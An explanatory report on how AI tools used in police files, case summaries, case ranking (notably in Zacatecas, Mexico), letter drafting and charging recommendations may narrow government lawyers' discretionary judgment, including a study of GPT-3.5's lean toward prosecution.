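# Risks to human judgment when government lawyers rely on AI for case decisions with ethical and social stakes

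## What government lawyers decide, and what they must weigh besides the law

Government lawyers act for the state. They include prosecutors, state and city attorneys, and counsel to ministries and agencies. They decide whom to charge with a crime, which lawsuits to settle, which judgments to appeal and when to drop a case. The law sometimes dictates the answer, but often it permits several outcomes and leaves the lawyer to choose among them, a power called discretion. That choice depends on mercy, hardship, the public interest and the effects on people outside the case. AI systems can now summarise case files, rank cases, draft documents and recommend outcomes for these lawyers. The risk is that a lawyer who relies on such a system will keep signing the decisions but give less and less thought to these considerations.

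### Whom the lawyer serves

The State Bar of Arizona's *Government Lawyers Ethics Manual* covers a wide range of lawyers, including general counsel to the state, counties, towns, agencies, school districts and individual officials. Their clients differ from private clients, who set their own goals and may forgive a debt out of kindness or fight a hopeless case out of spite. Governments, as the Australian law firm Holding Redlich points out, have no legitimate private interest in performing their functions, and they usually have more resources than their opponents.

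It isn't even settled who a government lawyer's client is. The American Bar Association (ABA) drafted its model rules of conduct, which US states adopt with changes, with a focus on private practice, according to Open Casebook's *The Ethics of Client Representation for State Attorneys General*. In a comment reproduced by the Illinois State Bar Association (2016), the ABA says the client may be one agency, a branch of government, or the government as a whole, and declines to define it further. Washington, D.C.'s rule makes the employing agency the client, but a committee of its bar began re-examining that rule in 2018, according to the D.C. Bar's *Proposed Changes to Rule 1.6(k)*. Kansas leans towards the government as a whole, judging by the comment on state lawyers quoted in Hart's *Are You My Client*. A piece in The Canberra Times went further and argued that Australia's rules seem to give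 government lawyers a primary duty to the public interest.

There is a decent case for treating the agency as the client. Officials need to speak candidly to their lawyer, and nobody elected the lawyer to work out what the public wants. But a lawyer who owes loyalty only to the agency has little basis for objecting if the agency wants something harsh. The question of whom the lawyer serves matters more in government because the lawyer may also make the decision. According to a passage in Hart's material, government lawyers may have authority over legal matters that a private client would normally decide. The usual examples are whether to settle and whether to appeal. So there may be no client who will consider the decision after the lawyer does.

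Whoever the client is, ABA Model Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer to exercise independent professional judgment and give candid advice. It also permits the lawyer to raise moral, economic, social and political factors as well as law. According to a comment on Minnesota's near-identical rule (*Rule 2.1 Advisor*, Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), purely technical advice can be inadequate, especially where costs or effects on other people are the main considerations. But because raising these factors is optional, a lawyer who never does so will rarely be in breach.

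Prosecutors have a heavier duty. Under the comment to Model Rule 3.8, which the Texas District and County Attorneys Association reprints as *Rule 3.8: Special Responsibilities of a Prosecutor*, a prosecutor is "a minister of justice" and not simply an advocate. The rule's specific obligations are mostly procedural, such as bringing no charge without probable cause, disclosing evidence that helps the defence, and acting on new evidence that a convicted person is innocent. The rule does not cover when a prosecutor should spare someone whose guilt is provable.

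### The two questions in a charging decision

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor for England and Wales, has set out in unusual detail how its prosecutors decide whether to prosecute. Under *The Code for Crown Prosecutors*, they ask first whether the evidence is sufficient and then whether a prosecution is in the public interest.

Evidence is sufficient if it gives a realistic prospect of conviction, meaning that an objective and reasonable court, properly directed on the law, would be more likely than not to convict. The court itself must be sure of guilt, which is a higher standard. The prosecutor checks whether the evidence is admissible, reliable and credible, and whether other material might change that assessment. A case that fails this test does not go ahead, however serious the allegation.

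If a case passes, government lawyers then apply the public-interest test, deciding whether the state should act at all, given the people affected and the wider effects. The CPS gives its prosecutors seven questions to consider at this stage.

- **How serious is the offence?** The more serious it is, the likelier a prosecution.
- **How culpable is the suspect?** Planning, gain, a previous record and a risk of repetition all raise culpability. Coercion or exploitation lowers it, and significant illness or disability may make a prosecution less likely.
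- **What are the victim's circumstances, and what harm did the victim suffer?** Prosecutors take account of the victim's vulnerability and views, any motive of prejudice, and whether a trial would itself damage the victim's health.
- **How old and how mature was the suspect?** For anyone under 18, prosecutors must consider the child's welfare and any disproportionate damage to the child's prospects.
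- **What is the impact on the community?** An offence that is common locally may count as more serious for that reason.
- **Is prosecution a proportionate response?** Prosecutors may set the cost of the case against the likely penalty, but may not decide on cost alone.
- **Do sources of information need protecting?** Details aired in open court could harm informants, investigations or national security.

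The CPS tells prosecutors that the questions on the list are not exhaustive, that their weight varies with the facts, and that one factor alone may outweigh several on the other side. Once there is enough evidence, however, a prosecution will usually follow unless the factors against it outweigh those in favour. A prosecutor may also choose a middle course, which in England is an out-of-court disposal such as a caution. Many countries have some form of diversion, which sends the case to treatment, restitution or a similar programme instead of prosecution.

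Some legal systems try to avoid asking whether a prosecution is in the public interest. Article 112 of Italy's constitution obliges prosecutors to bring criminal proceedings. German law imposes a similar duty but relaxes it for lesser offences where guilt is slight and no public interest calls for a prosecution. England has never had a rule of mandatory prosecution, as the CPS reminds its prosecutors. Scotland kept its public-interest test when it tightened the evidential one in June 2026, according to *Revised Prosecution Code published* from COPFS, the Scottish prosecution service. Japan's code of criminal procedure explicitly allows discretionary non-prosecution, letting a prosecutor drop a provable case because of the suspect's character, age, circumstances or conduct since the offence. A mandatory rule is meant to ensure equal treatment and give some protection against political favours.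 But no state has the staff to prosecute everything, so some of the choosing probably moves to places where it is harder to see, such as the police station or the assessment of the evidence.

Government lawyers also do not always use the discretion they have. At a National Academies workshop on prosecution in the United States, the Harvard law professor Alexandra Natapoff described a system in which prosecutors file over 13 million misdemeanour cases a year. In some jurisdictions they decline as few as 5 percent of cases at the outset, though 30 to 50 percent are later dismissed. Natapoff said that in the weeks or months before dismissal, defendants may sit in jail, or lose a job, benefits or immigration status, over a case that a prosecutor could have dropped on the first day. Anyone who argues that AI will erode careful human judgment has to take into account how little of it many of these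 cases receive now.

### The civil counterparts

Much of a government lawyer's work is outside criminal law, but it raises the same two questions in different terms. A public housing authority's lawyer may be dealing with a tenant who is behind on rent and can legally be evicted. An immigration ministry's lawyer must decide whether to seek a person's removal from the country, and whether to appeal if a tribunal lets that person stay. A welfare department may be able to enforce a debt against someone who cannot pay both the debt and the rent. The state would probably win in all of these cases, but someone still has to decide whether it should try.

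Australia's model litigant duty sets out some of what government lawyers must weigh besides the law. It binds the Commonwealth, meaning the federal government, and its fullest wording is in the *Legal Services Directions 2017*. Agencies must assess their own prospects early, pay legitimate claims without a lawsuit, and not make an opponent prove facts the agency already knows to be true. They must not take advantage of a claimant who lacks the resources to litigate. They may appeal only if they believe they have reasonable prospects of success or the public interest justifies it. The duty goes beyond lawyers' ordinary ethical obligations, but agencies may still defend their interests firmly.

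The Legal Services Directions 2025 took effect on 2 March 2026 and left the model litigant duty largely unchanged, according to Hall & Wilcox's *A refresher of the model litigant obligations under the Legal Services Directions 2025*. Enforcement is weak because only the Attorney-General can enforce the duty or apply to have it enforced, and under the Attorney-General's Department's *Guidance Note 18* an opposing party cannot raise a breach in the proceedings. Hall & Wilcox note that courts have still sometimes considered alleged breaches when dealing with costs. Under the settlement rules, as described in Mallesons' *The new Legal Services Directions commence 2 March 2026*, a settlement of a claim that the Commonwealth brought must accord with legal principle and practice and be in the Commonwealth's interests. Neither requirement mentions hardship, so a lawyer who wants to be lenient with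 a sick debtor has to argue that leniency satisfies both, or refer the case upwards as exceptional.

Australia's Robodebt debt recovery scheme is the obvious warning. The government often took a person's annual income from tax records, averaged it across fortnights and recalculated their benefits from the average (InDaily Queensland, *A question of ethics*, 2023). If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then earned nothing and lived on benefits in the second, averaging would assign them A$1,000 of income in every fortnight. Benefits that the department had paid correctly would then look like a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Commissioner Catherine Holmes also found the in-house legal teams of the two departments involved "compromised" (Neilson, *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned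 in robodebt report*, 2023).

Robodebt is an imperfect example of discretion gone wrong, because the scheme was unlawful from the start and used simple arithmetic, not a language model. It is relevant here only because the government sent citizens the result of a calculation as a legal demand, and the lawyers whose job was to give independent advice did not stop it.

### A constructed example: the carer

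The following case is invented. A woman of 45 with no criminal record takes £40 of food from a supermarket. Cameras record the theft, a guard stops her at the door, and she admits it in interview. She works as a care assistant, and her employer dismisses anyone with a conviction for dishonesty. At home she looks after a disabled brother, who has no one else to care for him.

The evidence is complete, so the decision depends on the public-interest test. The table lists what a careful lawyer would want to weigh, and whether a police report written to prove a theft would be likely to include each item.

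| What the lawyer would weigh | Which way it tends | In the police report? |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the food; any threat to staff | Low value against prosecution, a threat in favour | Yes |
| No previous convictions | Against | Yes |
| Her admission | Opens the way to a caution | Yes |
| The shop's view; how common theft is locally | Often in favour | In part |
| Why she took food: hunger, debt, illness, pressure from someone else | Usually against | Only what she said in interview |
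| Loss of her job on conviction | Against | Probably not |
| Her brother's care, and what could replace it | Against | No |
| Whether her employer's checks would reveal a caution | Affects which alternative to choose | No |
| Whether help exists that would prevent a repeat | Against, if it does | No |

A conscientious officer might write down more than this, but has little reason to ask about the brother, who is neither a witness nor a victim. The police do give a view on the public interest, but they give it in support of a charge they want. Under the CPS's *Director's Guidance on Charging* (2020), their request for a charging decision must explain why both parts of the test are met. In a case this small, the police may be entitled to charge without asking a prosecutor, who would then review the file only afterwards, before the first hearing.

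The CPS's seven questions do not quite cover the brother either. The question about future prospects concerns suspects under 18, and the one about proportionality is mostly about cost and case management. The list is not exhaustive, so a lawyer can still consider him, but the lawyer has to think of him. Under the Code, the suspect or her representative may send the prosecutor information about him, and the prosecutor may invite it, but someone has to realise that there is something to ask about.

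The CPS asks prosecutors to consider prosecuting and leaving the hardship to the sentencing court, but here she would lose her job on conviction, whatever the sentence. A caution might also put the job at risk, since it can leave an entry on the police national computer, and an informal resolution might be the only outcome that keeps the household going. Prosecution can still be reasonable. The shop may have lost stock every week for a year, and a person with no dependants might fairly ask why they were charged for the same theft when she received an informal resolution. Two good lawyers could disagree about whether to charge her, but both would need to know about the brother before deciding.

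Now suppose the lawyer gives the police file to a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, and asks for a charging memo. Software splits the file and the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the memo is finished. These probabilities depend on training, in which developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model, first so that it predicts existing text well and later so that it produces answers that people or automated checks rate highly. This is why the result has the shape of a memo, with facts, law, analysis and usually a recommended outcome. Many current models also work through a problem at length before answering, and some can search databases if the office connects them.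 Their reasoning may be very good, but it still has to start from the file, the request, whatever the model can look up and the patterns left by training. The memo may well include a note that the file gives no information about dependants, because plenty of writing about prosecution mentions them, but the model has no information about this woman's brother if nobody wrote him down.

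## Where AI enters a case, and what it keeps from the lawyer's view

Before a lawyer asks a language model for a charging memo, other software may have turned an interview into a witness statement, selected the evidence worth reading, or changed the case's place in a queue. Information can be lost at each of these points, and a lawyer who sees only the result has little way of knowing what is missing. The table covers five such points in the order a file reaches them.

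| Point | What goes in | What comes out | The choice that moves to the tool | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police report | Recordings, transcripts, officers' notes | A statement or case report | Which remarks to put on paper, and in what words | Tone, dialect, remarks that prove nothing |
| Summary | The file, or hours of video | A few paragraphs, or a list of moments to watch | What counts as relevant | Anything nobody asked for |
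| Ranking | Fields in a case database | An ordered list | Which case a lawyer opens first | Anything that is not a field |
| Draft | Case data, a template, an instruction | A letter, memo or opinion | Which reasons appear, and in what order | Doubts, and reasons the template has no place for |
| Recommendation | The facts of the case, patterns from past ones | A score, a label or a proposed outcome | Which outcome the lawyer considers first | Circumstances that nobody recorded in past cases |

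### How much AI prosecutors use

Few offices use AI at all five points, and many use it at none. The broadest evidence is a Council of Europe survey, the Consultative Council of European Prosecutors' *Thematic study of the CCPE on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (17 October 2025). CCPE members in 31 states answered a questionnaire, and most reported either no general use of AI or early development. Prosecutors who used it mostly did so for simple tasks such as legal research, transcription, translation and anonymising decisions. Belgium, Czechia, Finland and Luxembourg give prosecutors access to Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant built on language models. Only a few states reported uses close to a decision, such as pilots that predict case outcomes.

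Some of these tasks are less simple than they sound. Luxembourg's prosecutors use Copilot for document analysis, among other things, and a prosecutor who asks it what matters in a document leaves that selection to the software. The official answers probably also miss some use of AI. Finland reported no systematic use but added that individual prosecutors may be experimenting. The United Kingdom is not among the 31 states.

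The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) in England and Wales does not use AI in legal decisions or to determine charging outcomes, according to Rowe's *CPS caught citing 'non-existent' cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says*. But it told Parliament in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026) that it is "actively piloting AI in a number of areas". In the same report, the CPS credits a casework app with saving 235,000 hours in a year. The app helps prosecutors make charging decisions, among other things, but the CPS presents it as digital innovation and automation and does not describe it as AI, so those hours should not be counted as evidence about AI.

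American offices describe a similar boundary. In October 2026 Sim Gill, the district attorney of Salt Lake County, Utah, told KSL (2026) that his prosecutors use AI to search body-camera footage and do legal research. They do not use it to write court motions, and Gill said the office would not delegate charging decisions to it. In Ventura County, California, prosecutors and public defenders both use AI cautiously, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public defenders* (2026).

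The typical office uses AI in the work leading up to a decision, but not to make the final decision. That is a sensible place to start, though it does not remove the risk to judgment, because the earlier work determines what information the lawyer has when deciding.

### The police report

The carer's brother was missing from the police file because nobody had asked about him. AI can also lose things that someone did mention.

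Police in England and Wales turn witness interviews into written statements and summarise the case in a report before a charging decision. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists both jobs among 15 police tasks that language models could take on within five years. Forces have already tried using models for some of these tasks. To produce a statement, the model turns an interview transcript into a chronological account. It chooses which remarks to include and how to word them, which used to be the officer's job.

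Calder and colleagues identify 17 risks in such tools. A model's safety filters may remove swearing, even where the exact words matter. The model may tone down a victim's emotion, or misread dialect or the speech of someone with a learning difficulty. It may also invent details. In a trial at Hertfordshire Constabulary, a generated statement described a woman as being of average height with brown hair, although nobody in the interview had said what she looked like.

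Their main concern is the integrity of evidence, but the same losses affect the public-interest test. Suppose a shopkeeper says in an interview, "She was crying the whole time. I don't want her in court, I just want it to stop." A statement organised around the theft might record the theft and the value of the goods but leave out the suspect's distress and the shopkeeper's wishes. The prosecutor, who has to consider the victim's views, would then not see them.

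One of the 15 tasks is to check a statement for missing "points to prove", the facts that a particular offence requires. None of the 15 is aimed at finding facts, such as hardship, that might count against prosecuting someone who is plainly guilty. If forces automate only the search for missing proof, their files will cover guilt more completely but contain no more information about hardship than before.

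It is hard to say how often a model would leave out something that mattered. Calder and colleagues give 42 examples, most of them forecasts, and acknowledge that people leave things out of statements too. AI transcription could even help, because a full transcript preserves remarks that an officer taking notes would have skipped. But this helps only if someone keeps the transcript with the file and the lawyer reads it.

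Some UK police forces started using commercial AI tools before anyone had fully assessed them, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*. In June 2026 Alex Murray, the head of a new national centre called PoliceAI, said he had stepped in to stop some forces from using AI in court statements and other criminal justice work. According to the fuller account in Rzeczpospolita's *Brytyjski wymiar sprawiedliwości zmaga się z nowym problemem. Chodzi o AI*, Murray told only some forces to stop using AI to turn interview transcripts into statements, though some accounts made this sound like a general ban. He also suggested similar concerns about AI-made lists of the evidence that police must disclose to the defence. He knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI.

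A case in Derbyshire is more worrying, if the allegations are true. A detective there is under criminal investigation for allegedly telling a chatbot to produce case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions, and several rape convictions are under review, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026). Prosecutors had brought no charges against the detective by late August. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, is separately examining whether the officer used Copilot to create policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions (*IOPC investigating officer’s use of AI in criminal investigations*, 2026). Henrys reports in *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’* that the Crown Prosecution Service has been contacting defence teams and courts that the officer's conduct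 may have affected.

An officer can slant a file without AI, but a chatbot can rewrite the whole file around a desired answer in minutes, and the finished text may not reveal the instruction behind it. Gill has told police in Salt Lake County that officers who use AI to write a report should disclose it and check the contents themselves. With that disclosure, the prosecutor would at least know when to ask for the recording.

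The British pause looks temporary. Copilot is available to police forces through a national agreement with Microsoft, and officers can now take an online course in using it, according to the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026). Police Professional reports that PoliceAI is itself developing tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots beginning in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. One aim is to speed up charging decisions.

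### The summary

Five officers who spend 45 minutes at one incident can record nearly four hours of body-camera video. Gill gave this example to explain how Salt Lake County uses AI. The software makes the recordings searchable and directs prosecutors to moments that may matter, which they then watch themselves. Prosecutors still judge what the footage shows, but the software strongly influences which footage they watch.

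Mike Holley, the district attorney of Montgomery County, Texas, described a search of this sort to KSL. A man had been convicted of sexually abusing children, and before sentencing the prosecutors had to go through a large collection of his Snapchat messages. They asked an AI tool to find any messages he had exchanged with someone who identified as a child. It quickly found some, and the prosecutors checked them against the original records before showing them to the judge.

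That check would expose a message the tool had misread, but not one it had missed or a subject nobody had searched for. This limitation probably did little harm in the Texas case, since the prosecutors knew what they needed and found it. But a prosecutor might search a teenage shoplifter's phone for messages about selling stolen goods. Even if the search worked perfectly, the prosecutor might never see the messages in which an older man threatens to hurt the boy unless he steals. Under the CPS's public-interest questions, that coercion would lower the boy's culpability.

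A written summary can leave out information in the same way, but the omission is harder to notice because the lawyer may not have typed a search term. Suppose the carer had mentioned, near the end of her interview, that she had to get home to her brother. A summary of the evidence of theft could reasonably leave this out. A current model asked for anything that bears on the public interest would probably include it, perhaps more reliably than a lawyer with thirty files to get through that morning. The result therefore depends heavily on the instruction, which in an office tool a developer may write once and apply to every case. A decision about what matters in thousands of cases can then be mistaken for a technical setting.

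Summaries may also treat people differently. Calder and colleagues cite research on health care records in which AI summaries emphasized different things depending on the patient's gender, and they warn that police summaries could do the same. They add that such errors are hard to measure because there is no agreed standard for a good summary.

Whether a summary makes matters worse depends on what the lawyer would have read without it. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* says the average fraud case in Britain contains over 4 million documents. It announced in July 2026 that PoliceAI would pilot automatic summaries of digital material, with the aim of extending them to all forces in 2027. Nobody can read 4 million documents, so a summary may show the lawyer things they would otherwise never see. Calder and colleagues make a similar point about searching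 video, where finding some relevant frames is better than finding none. But the file on a shop theft may be only twenty pages long. A lawyer can read that in a quarter of an hour, so a summary would save very little time and might omit the one sentence about a brother.

### The ranking: Zacatecas

A ranking affects judgment earlier than a summary does, because it can keep a lawyer from ever opening a case. *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* (Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how a ranking works. It describes a system that university researchers built with the state prosecutor's office in Zacatecas, in north-central Mexico.

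By August 2024 the office's database held over 234,000 investigation files, and roughly 55,000 from previous years were still open. In an average month 1,831 new cases arrived, while staff formally closed 746 and resolved 217 through alternatives such as settlement. At that rate the backlog grows by almost 870 cases a month, so a person or a software system has to decide which cases get attention.

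The system covers cases in the intake unit, which receives complaints and resolves the easier ones. Each week it estimates the probability that each open case will "finalise" within six months, and lists the 300 highest for staff. The estimates come from a random forest, a method that trains many decision trees on different samples of past cases and combines their predictions. To test the system, the researchers repeatedly trained it on data up to a certain date and compared its predictions with what happened next.

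The model's average precision was 0.74, so about 220 of the 300 cases on a typical list finalised within six months. A random selection of 300 would have included about 77 such cases. Ranking cases by how often cases involving the same type of crime had closed in the past did no better than chance.

However, it predicts movement out of the unit. A case counts as finalised if no further prosecution is feasible, but also if the unit transfers it elsewhere, which may bring the victim no closer to an answer.

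The inputs come from administrative records:

- the type of crime, when the case opened and whether it began with an arrest
- how many procedural events staff have logged, and how recently
- milestones such as warrants, referrals to conciliation and detention
- the workload and closing record of the assigned lawyer
- similar figures for the unit and for the type of crime

The strongest single predictor was the number of times in the past year that the case had been re-entered in the system after moving between units, so cases that have been moving tend to keep moving. The database contains a brief narrative of each alleged crime, but these groups of inputs do not include it. The office has not digitised the fuller documents or the evidence, so they are not in the database.

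In one invented case, neighbours are arguing over a broken fence, and staff have transferred the file twice and recently referred it to conciliation. In another, a woman reported threats from a former partner eight months ago, then stopped answering the phone, and staff have logged nothing since. The model will probably rank the fence dispute high and the threats low. A prosecutor ranking them by possible harm would reverse the order and would want to know why the woman stopped answering. The model cannot take the reason into account because it receives her silence only as a number of days without an event.

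The list is defensible only if the time prosecutors save by clearing cases like the fence quickly goes to cases like the woman's. The system does not close anything itself, prosecutors may ignore it, and an office with no list may deal with whichever file is on top of the pile or whichever complainant is most insistent. But an office that measures itself by closures may well spend the saved time on the next 300 easy cases.

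Each week the researchers also take the 1,000 cases ranked least likely to finalise and flag those that may have passed the legal time limit for prosecution, so that staff can review them. The database does not record the exact subtype of each offence, so the system estimates the limit by averaging across the subtypes. For example, if a category of theft includes an ordinary form with a three-year limit and a violent form with an eight-year limit, the system would use five and a half years. It could then flag a violent theft that has been open for six years, although the state still has two years left to prosecute.

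About 32 percent of the bottom 1,000 cases exceeded the estimated limit. It is hard to tell how much the model contributes, because Sobrino and colleagues give the figure for a random selection as 23 percent in one place and 5 percent in another. They insist that a person must check the law before closing any case. With that check, the bottom list might help forgotten victims by bringing dormant files back to someone's attention, but it might also become an efficient way to write those files off.

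Sobrino and colleagues designed a randomised trial of the top list. Each week for six weeks, they would take the 600 highest-ranked cases, randomly assign 300 to priority review and leave the other 300 to the normal process. They would then follow all the cases for six months. They describe the trial as planned in one passage and ongoing in another, and they report no results. Even a clear success would leave the main question open, because they intend to compare only how many cases finalise and how fast. Every case would come from the top of the ranking, so the trial would not show what happens to the woman whose case is near the bottom.

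Early fairness checks found roughly even treatment across most types of crime, but clearer differences for property damage and more variation between municipalities. Sobrino and colleagues acknowledge that the model may favour the kinds of case that moved quickly in the past. If the office used to neglect a certain kind of complaint, the model will learn that such complaints are rarely finalised and will rank new ones low.

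Civil government lawyers have started sorting cases with AI too. Reuters reported in June 2024 that Brazil's Attorney General's Office, which defends the federal government in court, was bringing in OpenAI's models through Microsoft to screen and analyse thousands of lawsuits and flag those where the government needed to act. The office wanted to reduce costly losses in court. That aim is legitimate, but a list that puts expensive suits first could leave a small claim waiting even if the state ought to pay it.

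### The draft

The Crown Prosecution Service has published unusually precise details of a tool that drafts letters. Its *Correspondence Drafting Tool* record described the tool in August 2025, when it was in a test phase with 30 users. The tool fills in a standard template with structured data from the case management system. Fixed rules usually choose the template, and GPT-4, a language model, chooses it when the rules cannot. GPT-4 also puts legal language into plain words. Staff then review, amend and approve each letter.

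Judging by the usage figures, the model played a small part. Across 230 requests, it received about 424,000 tokens and produced about 20,000, or roughly 86 tokens (a few sentences) per request. The CPS states that the tool makes no decisions in the prosecution process, and on this evidence that description is fair.

Even so, a few sentences can matter to the person who receives them, such as a victim reading a letter about why the CPS dropped their case. If a model simplifies "a prosecution is not required in the public interest" to "we could not take your case forward", the victim can't tell whether the evidence was too weak or the CPS chose not to prosecute despite good evidence. A victim who thinks the evidence was weak has little reason to write back with facts about the harm they suffered. The staff who approve the letters may well catch this, but they would need to compare the wording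 with the reason for the decision, not just check that the letter reads well.

AI can also draft documents that bear more directly on a case decision. In France, prosecutors have been testing whether it can write official requests, such as applications to authorise searches or wiretaps, which a human prosecutor then checks and completes. The Consultative Council of European Prosecutors reports considerable time savings. The tests used closed files, so no suspect's treatment depended on them.

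Prometea, by contrast, has been used on real cases. The public prosecutor's office of the city of Buenos Aires began developing it in 2017, before today's language models. The lawyer answers a set of questions, and the system matches the case to earlier ones and fills in a draft legal opinion, which the lawyer reviews and signs. The cases include claims for housing support from the city, some by people with disabilities. The decisive fact in such a case may be unusual. For example, a wheelchair user may be unable to reach a hostel place that is listed as available. A system that matches cases on their common features will tend to draft the usual opinion, so the lawyer has to notice why this case is different. When applicants' cases really are alike, though, a quick opinion may spare them months without a home.

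Writing from scratch can show a lawyer what they don't know about a case. A lawyer who has nothing to write about the suspect's circumstances may call someone to find out. An AI draft already has a paragraph about them, and it may read well enough that the lawyer doesn't notice what is missing.

AI text can also reach the record without an official drafting tool. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a CPS prosecutor, apparently after seeing an AI answer in an internet search, relied on a nonexistent ruling when recording a decision to continue prosecuting a child.

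### The recommendation

Tools that propose an outcome are still rare in prosecutors' offices, and most of the known ones are experiments. France has tried predicting outcomes in common cases with similar facts, such as road traffic offences, with a prosecutor checking every prediction. It chose offences in which the "moral element", the French legal term for the offender's state of mind, needs little or no attention. That choice makes sense for deciding guilt but is less reassuring for deciding whether to prosecute, since a delivery driver convicted of a driving offence can lose the job that supports a family.

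Latvia's Office of the Prosecutor General is developing AI to make decisions on petty crime, such as minor theft, more consistent. The carer's case would fall within its scope. Consistency is valuable, particularly for someone who would otherwise get the harsher of two prosecutors. But the designers must first decide which facts make cases alike. They will find the value of the goods and any previous convictions in almost every file, but hardly any files will include information about a dependent brother.

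The best-known claim about an AI prosecutor comes from a December 2021 report in the South China Morning Post. It said researchers in China had built a system that could choose a charge from a description of the case with more than 97 percent accuracy. They had trained it on about 17,000 cases, and the district prosecution office in Pudong, Shanghai, had tested it, though the report did not describe routine use. The system covered eight common crimes, including theft, dangerous driving and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a charge the authorities have also used against dissenters. If accuracy was measured by how often the system picked the same charge as earlier prosecutors, the figure shows that the system can copy them, including in cases where a wiser prosecutor would have brought no charge.

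Durham police used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool in live cases to sort suspects by their predicted risk of reoffending, and the result helped determine who could enter a diversion programme. The tool, which is listed in the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *UK AI Justice Atlas*, relied largely on criminal history, along with facts such as age. Officers could depart from the result, but the calculation did not include the suspect's reasons for offending.

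Holley explained to KSL why he would not let AI decide such matters on its own. He compared a teenager who steals a tie for a job interview with someone who steals for the thrill of it. The right outcome probably differs between them, even though the offence may be the same. The two thefts could look identical in a database that records the item, its price and the suspect's record.

A language model can do better than a database here, because it can read the teenager's explanation if the file contains one. It also needs no special project or procurement, since any lawyer with access to Copilot or a similar assistant can paste in the facts of a case and ask what to do.

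## What AI recommends when the law leaves a choice

A lawyer who gives a language model a case and asks what to do will usually get a proposed outcome with reasons. The proposal should depend on the facts, but it may also depend on a default lean, a tendency to favour one outcome, such as prosecution, whatever the facts or the role the model is given. A lean is almost impossible to spot in a single case, because a well-argued memo for charging one shoplifter looks the same whether or not the model would have written a similar memo about every shoplifter. Researchers look for a lean by running a model on many cases, or by running one case many times and changing a single fact.

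### Twenty police reports and 140,000 memos

Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, did both with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. To look for racial bias, they obtained real reports of arrests for theft and drug offences from police in Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City, and picked 20 at random. They put 30 men's names into each report, half typical of Black Americans and half of White Americans, and stated each man's race.

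They also wrote a second version of each report with a legal flaw. Eight reports got a minor flaw, such as a small inconsistency or a procedural slip. Four got a moderate one, which cast doubt on the reliability or admissibility of some evidence. The remaining eight got a severe flaw that undermined the whole case, such as a misidentified suspect.

The researchers gave the model each version with four different instructions. Two were to help a prosecutor and two to help a defence lawyer, with a short and a detailed form of each. The model had to write a memo and give a score, with higher scores favouring prosecution. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the researchers repeated every request 30 times, producing over 140,000 memos.

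The table gives average scores for a Black suspect on a 100-point scale, where scores above 50 favour charging. They are derived from the regression coefficients that Pulvino and colleagues published.

| Instruction | Original report | Minor flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor, short | 88 | 85 | 85 | 60 |
| Prosecutor, detailed | 80 | 76 | 74 | 49 |
| Defence, short | 85 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
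| Defence, detailed | 74 | 70 | 68 | 39 |

Fourteen of the sixteen average scores favour charging. With the detailed defence instruction, a minor flaw lowered the score by 4 points, a moderate flaw by 6 and a severe flaw by 35. Even severe flaws lowered the score less with the short instructions, so a prosecutor who typed a quick request about a severely flawed case would still, on average, have got a score that favoured charging.

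Race made almost no difference. White suspects scored about half a point higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pulvino and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's work against racial bias may explain this, or that the tendency to favor prosecution was strong enough to outweigh everything else. They also warn that a newer model might be more influenced by a name because it is better at picking up detail.

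The case of a high school student caught with a marijuana vape scored 68.5 on average, and that of a person accused of shoplifting $13 of goods scored 70.9. Many American prosecutors now divert or drop cases like these. In another report, police stopped someone only for handing out flyers on a public sidewalk, then searched them and found a gram or two of crack cocaine. The memo cited the seriousness of the offence and the public interest in prosecuting drug crimes, but did not mention that the search was probably unlawful. When memos did mention a legal problem, the average score fell to about 45, but 36 percent of those memos still recommended prosecution.

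### How much those scores prove

The best evidence that the model leans toward prosecution comes from the detailed prosecutor instruction. It included diversion as an option, caseloads and limited resources as factors to consider, and an explanation that a score below 50 suited cases of low public interest. The model still gave the original reports an average score of 80.

The results from the other three instructions are weaker evidence than they look. The short prosecutor instruction offered only charging or dismissal, so a model could not propose treatment. The short instructions also used ten-point scales on which 1 meant near-certain dismissal. If the researchers multiplied those scores by ten, as they appear to have done, even a hopeless case would get 10 out of 100, and the true midpoint would be closer to 55.

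Both defence instructions called for a prediction of what the prosecutor was likely to do, so a high score is a forecast of charges. It may have been a good forecast, since some American offices rarely decline misdemeanour cases at the outset. A memo can predict charges without supporting them, just as a defence lawyer can, though Pulvino and colleagues read the high defence scores as a sign that the lean towards prosecution persists when the role changes.

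A drop of 4 points for minor flaws may be about right, because the researchers designed those flaws not to seriously undermine the core evidence. A drop of only 6 points for flaws that could create reasonable doubt is harder to defend.

No human prosecutors scored the same 20 reports, which is the biggest gap, so we can't tell whether GPT-3.5-Turbo was harsher than the offices that handled the real cases. Starting in favour of charging isn't necessarily an error, since English prosecutors also do so once there is enough evidence. The concern is that a recommendation might stay the same when the facts should change it.

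The experiment changed only facts about proof and legality. None of the altered reports included personal circumstances such as a sick child, a debt or a disabled brother. The experiment therefore shows what the model recommended when the file contained very little about the suspect, as many real files do, but not what it would have recommended with more information.

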